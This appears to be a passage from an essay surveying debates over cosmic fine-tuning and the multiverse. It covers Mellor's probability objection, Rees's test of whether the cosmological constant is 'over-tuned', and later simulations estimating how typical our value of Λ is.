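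Palonen thinks we should use only the fact that our own universe is habitable. We don't know which universe in a multiverse is ours, but averaging over all of them gives the same chance of fine-tuning as for a single universe. We are like a fish that can't see any others and has to reason about itself, rather than a fisherman who can see the whole catch and may reason about what some fish or other is like. This argument assumes that we observe one particular universe, however its constants turn out. Someone who reasons as a random observer would reject that assumption, because a barren universe has no observers.

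Palonen also warns that almost everything happens somewhere in a large enough multiverse. If our evidence were only that something had happened somewhere, nearly every theory would predict it and science would stop. Alvin Plantinga made a similar objection using the example of a poker player who keeps getting suspiciously good hands. In a multiverse, some honest player is bound to be that lucky. Schell replies that most observers who meet such a player have met a cheat. Under self-sampling, ordinary reasoning therefore still works, and a multiverse helps explain only those features that affect whether anyone exists to observe them.

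In *The Multiverse*, Butterfield (2025) favours a scheme by Hartle and Srednicki that treats the assumption about how typical we are as a separate hypothesis, to be tested against evidence together with the physical theory and a description of our situation as observers. Reasoning as a random observer is then one option among several, and logic alone does not require it. Butterfield finds the scheme convincing but very hard to apply outside simplified models, and is undecided about whether the cosmologists' multiverse exists.

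### Planets and ancestors

Friederich doubts that examples with urns and dice can settle the argument, and looks for real cases that resemble the multiverse more closely. One is Earth, whose size, chemistry and distance from the Sun have to be about right for life. Hardly anyone finds this a deep mystery, because there are a great many planets and we could only have found ourselves on a habitable one.

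But suppose we had no evidence of other planets. Manson and Michael Thrush think it would be absurd to object that other planets can't explain why *this* one is habitable. Friederich thinks someone could consistently make that objection and attribute Earth's habitability to luck. Palonen takes this position on planets. If our evidence were only that some planet is like Earth, even a bad theory of how solar systems form would predict it, given enough planets.

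The other case is our ancestors over the past 500 million years, all of whom survived long enough to reproduce. Natural selection explains why they were generally well adapted, but not why nobody in this enormous group failed to reproduce. One answer is that we picked them out *as* our ancestors, so they must all have had offspring. Another is that they, and we, were lucky. Biologists can switch between these answers without affecting their work, because they know that many of our ancestors' siblings and cousins died without offspring.

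Friederich concludes that both cases look easy only because we have independent evidence of the other planets and the other animals. Without it, people could argue about them just as they argue about universes. Accepted standards of reasoning may therefore not settle whether the inference from fine-tuning is a fallacy. Independent evidence of other universes would make the question as unimportant as it is for planets. Friederich notes that in some versions of the multiverse, a collision between our bubble universe and another could have left traces that astronomers might detect.

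## How the sizes are distributed: Mellor's objection and Rees's test

A shopper knows roughly how common each size is, so someone with very long arms can reasonably be surprised when a shop's only jacket fits, but someone of average build can't. The equivalent for universes would be a probability for each set of constants. Mellor argues that a single universe's constants have no probability of the relevant kind, so there is nothing surprising for a multiverse to explain. Rees also needs probabilities for his claim that observations could refute the analogy, because whether they do depends on how common universes like ours are among the habitable ones.

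### Improbable in what sense?

Mellor's argument in *Too Many Universes* depends on distinguishing two kinds of probability. A physical probability is a chance that exists in the world regardless of what anyone knows about it, such as a radium atom's chance of decaying within a year. An epistemic probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a claim. Once a tossed coin has landed under a cup, the result is no longer a matter of chance, but for someone who hasn't looked, the epistemic probability of heads is still 1/2.

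The argument then runs as follows:

1. Only physical probabilities explain events. A cause explains its effect by giving it a high enough chance of happening.
2. The initial conditions of a single universe have no physical probability, because nothing came before them that could have given them one.
3. Their "improbability" is therefore merely epistemic. It means only that what we know gives us no reason to expect these values instead of others.
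4. Epistemic improbability of this kind does not call for an explanation.

Mellor concludes that fine-tuning gives us no reason to look for other universes. One of his examples is a coin that lands on its edge. The mechanics of tossing give this outcome a very low physical probability, so it makes sense to ask whether something raised that probability, such as a groove in the table. But nothing like a toss precedes the initial conditions of a single universe, so those conditions have no low physical probability that something could have raised.

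Mellor answers Leslie's firing squad in the same way. Survival is surprising because we know from experience of guns and people that trained marksmen have a low physical probability of all missing. The story therefore assumes a low physical probability, which is what is in dispute about the universe. It does refute the idea that nothing needs explaining if we couldn't have observed the alternative, but Mellor doesn't rely on that idea.

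Mellor thinks a multiverse changes the question from why life exists to where it exists. Fish can live only in water, so it is no surprise to find them there, but this doesn't explain why there is any water. Similarly, if there are many universes, life will be in the habitable ones, but this doesn't explain why ours is habitable.

The fourth premise is the weakest. In 1978 the mathematician John McKay noticed that 196,884, a coefficient in an important function from number theory, is one more than 196,883, a number from the study of an enormous symmetry group called the Monster. Neither number could have been different, so the coincidence had no physical probability. Mathematicians still thought it needed explaining, and they eventually found a connection between the two subjects. Mellor could reply that his argument is about events, not mathematical facts, but the initial conditions of everything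 are not much like ordinary events either.

Rejecting the fourth premise doesn't give Rees his probabilities, though. If we know nothing about how the constants came about, we can't infer that every value is equally likely, and we may have no probability distribution for them at all.

### Could physics supply the probabilities?

A theory in which a physical process generates universes might give our constants a physical probability. They would have one if, for example, inflation keeps producing bubble universes and a random process sets the constants in each. Mellor replies that this only moves the problem back, because the process has its own laws and initial conditions, and nothing earlier gave those a physical probability. If they need no explanation, neither did the initial conditions of a single universe. If they do, we need a further process to explain them, and so on without end.

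This is a good reply to anyone who hopes a multiverse will leave nothing unexplained, but few scientific explanations do that. Plate tectonics explains earthquakes even if we can't say why the Earth has plates, and bubble universes might explain our value of the cosmological constant, Λ, even if we can't explain inflation.

Mellor's argument is more effective against the inference from fine-tuning to a multiverse. If our constants have a low physical probability only because some process generates universes, we can't use that low probability as our reason for believing in the process, because we would already have to believe in it to accept the probability.

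This objection may be avoidable, because even a single universe could have constants with physical probabilities. Stoeger, Ellis and Kirchner point out in *Multiverses and Cosmology* that some constants may take their values only in transitions after a universe has begun. If such a transition is random, each value has a chance, whether or not there are other universes. Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024) likewise say in *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation* that some physical mechanism must allow Λ to vary, but that the probabilities work the same way whether the other universes exist or were merely possible. So Mellor's second premise covers only what was fixed from the start, though anyone who calls Λ physically improbable still has to find the mechanism that lets it vary.

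### A suit that fits too well

A suit off the rail should fit well enough to wear. If it matched the customer's measurements to a thousandth of an inch, the customer would suspect that a tailor had made it for them. Rees proposes a similar test in his Edge essay, in which the analogy would fail if our universe were "even more specially tuned than our presence requires".

His simplest example is the Earth's orbit. Eccentricity measures how far an orbit departs from a circle, from 0 for a perfect circle to nearly 1 for a very elongated ellipse. On a highly eccentric orbit, water would boil when the Earth was closest to the Sun and freeze when farthest away, but an eccentricity of 0.1 would not harm life. If all eccentricities from 0 to 1 are equally likely, and we could have evolved only on a planet with 0.1 or less, the chance that ours would be below 0.00001 is 0.00001 / 0.1, or 1 in 10,000.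 Rees says that such a nearly perfect circle would be a strong argument against the theory. The Earth's actual eccentricity is about 0.017, which is consistent with the theory because roughly one habitable orbit in six would be at least that round.

Rees also applies the test to a theory from the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who suggested that everything we see is a rare random fluctuation in an infinite and eternal universe. Small fluctuations are far more common than large ones, so if Boltzmann were right, we should expect to find ourselves in the smallest one that could contain us. The most probable would be a single disembodied brain imagining the rest. The sky contains far more order than our existence needs, which counts heavily against the theory.

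In his 2004 paper, Rees works through the case of Λ. Let *L* be the largest value that allows galaxies to form, and suppose that Λ is equally likely to take any value up to *L* and beyond. Observers exist only where Λ is below *L*, so the chance that they find a value of *x* or less is

P(Λ ≤ *x* | Λ ≤ *L*) = *x* / *L*

Rees's test compares our universe only with other habitable ones, so the full range of possible values does not matter. The result is the same whether one universe in a thousand is habitable or one in 10^120.

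Rees estimates that our Λ is 5 to 10 times below the limit, which puts us between the 10th and 20th percentiles of universes where galaxies could form, a little low but unremarkable. If Λ were a thousand times below the limit, we would be at the 0.1th percentile. He calls a value *thousands* of times below the limit "overkill precision" and says it would cast doubt on the assumption that all values are equally likely. Λ might then be zero for some fundamental reason, or it might have only a few possible values, with all the others too large for galaxies to form.

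Sorini and colleagues trace the assumption of equal likelihood to the physicist Steven Weinberg, who argued in the 1980s that no known physics makes zero a special value for Λ. The assumption is less arbitrary than it looks, because the habitable values are a tiny part of the possible range, and almost any smooth probability curve is nearly flat over such a short stretch. Weinberg also saw that observers don't need Λ to be exactly zero, so on this reasoning it should be small but probably not zero. About a decade later, observations of exploding stars showed that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, as it would with a small positive Λ. That success is one reason many cosmologists take this kind of argument seriously.

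### Objections to the test

Stoeger and colleagues object that a flat distribution makes every value in the habitable range equally likely, so it gives us no reason to expect Λ near the upper limit. They suggest that galaxies should be most likely in the middle of the range, and ask why a value close to the limit shouldn't count as the over-tuned one. Any universe is "over-tuned" in the sense that it has exactly the properties it has.

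They are right that the lowest thousandth of the range is as probable as any other thousandth, but it differs from the others because a rival hypothesis predicts it. If some unknown principle forced Λ to be zero or very close to it, a value in the lowest thousandth would be almost certain, so finding one would favour that principle over the flat distribution by a factor of about 1,000. A value between 73.4 and 73.5 percent of the limit would be just as improbable on the flat distribution, but nobody has a theory that predicts it. The test therefore works best as a comparison between hypotheses, and Rees names the rivals he has in mind.

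Stoeger and colleagues also say that an improbable result doesn't disprove anything, since it is still possible. This is true, but requiring an impossible result would keep us from rejecting far too many theories. Aguirre, in *On making predictions in a multiverse*, imagines testing whether a coin is fair by this standard, under which even 10,000 heads in a row wouldn't show that it was unfair. We would normally decide the coin was unfair long before then, and Aguirre thinks we can reject a theory of the multiverse on the same grounds. The difference is that we can toss a coin again if we suspect bad luck, but we can measure the constants of only one universe.

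Their most serious objection is that the test presupposes a distribution nobody has derived. A surprisingly low Λ might show only that physicists were wrong to expect large values, or that life has requirements we don't know about. It would not settle whether other universes exist. They also argue, much as Mellor does, that the probabilities don't apply at all if there is only one universe. They regard the test as a "consistency check" on a proposed multiverse, not as evidence that one exists.

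Rees concedes much of this. He says that the method needs a specific theory to give the probability of each value, and Livio and Rees admit that no cosmological model can yet do so. With that caveat, the test can refute the combined claim that many universes exist, that Λ has a certain distribution among them, and that we are typical observers, but a failure wouldn't show which part is wrong. Passing the test also supports the multiverse less than Rees suggests in the Edge essay, where he writes that the concept "would be corroborated" if our universe proved typical in its other numbers too. Our placement in the 10th to 20th percentile still depends on assuming a flat distribution.

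### Counting stars

The 2004 calculation uses a sharp limit on Λ, with galaxies below it and none above. Galaxies and stars actually become gradually rarer as Λ increases, so later calculations weight each value of Λ by the number of observers it would produce. They usually assume that this number is proportional to the amount of matter that turns into stars.

Some of this work supported Rees. Peacock (2007), in *Testing anthropic predictions for Lambda and the CMB temperature*, allowed for observers at different stages of cosmic history and found our universe extremely typical of those with a positive Λ. More recent results are less favourable.

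In *Galaxy Formation Efficiency and the Multiverse Explanation of the Cosmological Constant*, Barnes, Elahi and colleagues (2018) simulated universes with Λ between zero and 300 times our value. They found that even a tenfold increase has little effect on star formation. In our universe, star formation peaked about 3.5 billion years after the Big Bang, and Λ didn't start to speed up the expansion until about 7.6 billion years. A somewhat larger Λ would still have sped up the expansion too late to prevent most stars from forming. Total star formation falls significantly only when Λ is about 30 times larger than ours, well beyond the limit that Rees used. If Λ has a flat distribution across universes, the median observer would see a value 45 to 59 times ours, and only about 2 percent would see one as low as ours.

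*The fate of baryons in counterfactual universes* (2022) reports a milder result from a different set of simulations, with a median about ten times our value and about 10 percent of observers seeing a value as low as ours. Sorini and colleagues then used a simplified mathematical model instead of a full simulation, which let them follow star formation into the indefinite future and consider values up to 100,000 times ours. They put the median at 539 times our value and the chance of a value as low as ours at 0.5 percent.

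This is true even though 23 percent of our universe's ordinary matter eventually becomes stars in their model, close to the maximum of 27 percent for any Λ. It is true because values of Λ between 50 and 100 times ours fill an interval 50 times as wide as the one between zero and ours, and at least 5 percent of the matter in those universes still becomes stars. On a flat distribution, they would contain at least nine times as many observers as all the universes with a Λ no larger than ours.

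The model doesn't explicitly include the jets and winds from giant black holes, which can shut down star formation and might do so especially in universes with a large Λ. If they do, our value would look less unusual. The model also leaves out negative values of Λ, which make a universe collapse. And stars may be a poor guide to the number of observers. *Falsifiable anthropic model from the string landscape* (2026) gives the difficulty of counting observers as a reason to go back to a yes-or-no condition on whether a universe can support intelligent life.

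### The answer depends on the stock list

The results change much more with a different distribution. The energy density of empty space is proportional to the fourth power of an underlying energy scale. Sorini and colleagues calculate that if all values of that *scale*, rather than of Λ, are equally likely, the chance of a Λ as low as ours rises from 0.5 to 39 percent. The same assumption would also raise the chance in the "overkill" case, where Λ is a thousand times below a sharp limit, from 0.1 percent to about 18 percent (one in the fourth root of 1,000). Sorini and colleagues know of no good physical reason for this choice, and warn against adopting a distribution because it gives the desired answer. According to *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025), Weinberg's argument for a flat distribution of Λ still stands, but the distributions of most other cosmological quantities depend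 heavily on which theory one accepts.

Even a flat distribution is not enough if there are infinitely many observers, as in many models of inflation. Cosmologists then need a measure, a rule for comparing infinite quantities. Aguirre illustrates the problem with an infinite box of red and blue marbles. Someone who repeatedly takes out one of each will conclude that half are red, but someone who takes one red and two blue each time will conclude that a third are, and neither will ever run out. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, still describes the measure problem as unsolved.

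The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about Λ. The 2 percent figure from Barnes and colleagues assumes that any given piece of matter is equally likely to be in a universe with any value of Λ. They also tried two "causal" measures, which count only the observers within a limited region that light signals could connect. With these, 73 to 93 percent of observers see a Λ no larger than ours. The region shrinks as Λ grows, so these measures exclude most observers in universes with a large Λ, for reasons that have little to do with galaxies. Barnes and colleagues stress that agreement with observation is no reason to prefer a measure, because with enough freedom in choosing the measure, one could make any value of Λ practically certain.

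| Calculation | Median Λ (ours = 1) | Chance of a value as low as ours |
|---|---|---|
| Rees, sharp limit | 2.5 to 5 | 10 to 20% |
| Barnes and colleagues, weighted by mass | 45 to 59 | about 2% |
| *The fate of baryons in counterfactual universes* | about 10 | about 10% |
| Sorini and colleagues, flat in Λ | 539 | 0.5% |
| Sorini and colleagues, flat in the energy scale | 2.8 | 39% |
| Barnes and colleagues, causal measures | 0.07 to 0.65 | 73 to 93% |

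Under Rees's assumptions, our Λ no longer looks comfortably typical. A chance of 10 percent is unremarkable, but 0.5 percent is closer to the 0.1 percent that he would have found suspicious. The estimates still differ by a factor of about twenty even for a flat distribution, so it is too early to say that the analogy has failed its test. Barnes and colleagues add that a prediction 50 or 60 times too large is poor, but far better than the famous one that is wrong by a factor of 10^120.

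Sorini and colleagues suggest that a multiverse might account for our Λ better if other quantities varied too, but it might also do much worse. If the early ripples were larger (a higher Q, in Rees's notation), galaxies could form before a large Λ stopped them. Rees himself says that if high-Q universes were more common, we should be surprised not to find ourselves in one, with a higher Λ as well. Aguirre reports that if both Q and the number of photons per atomic nucleus can vary, universes with a Λ 10^17 times ours could arguably support observers. If such universes are common, our Λ is extremely small even for a habitable universe, though it may still be typical if they are rare enough.
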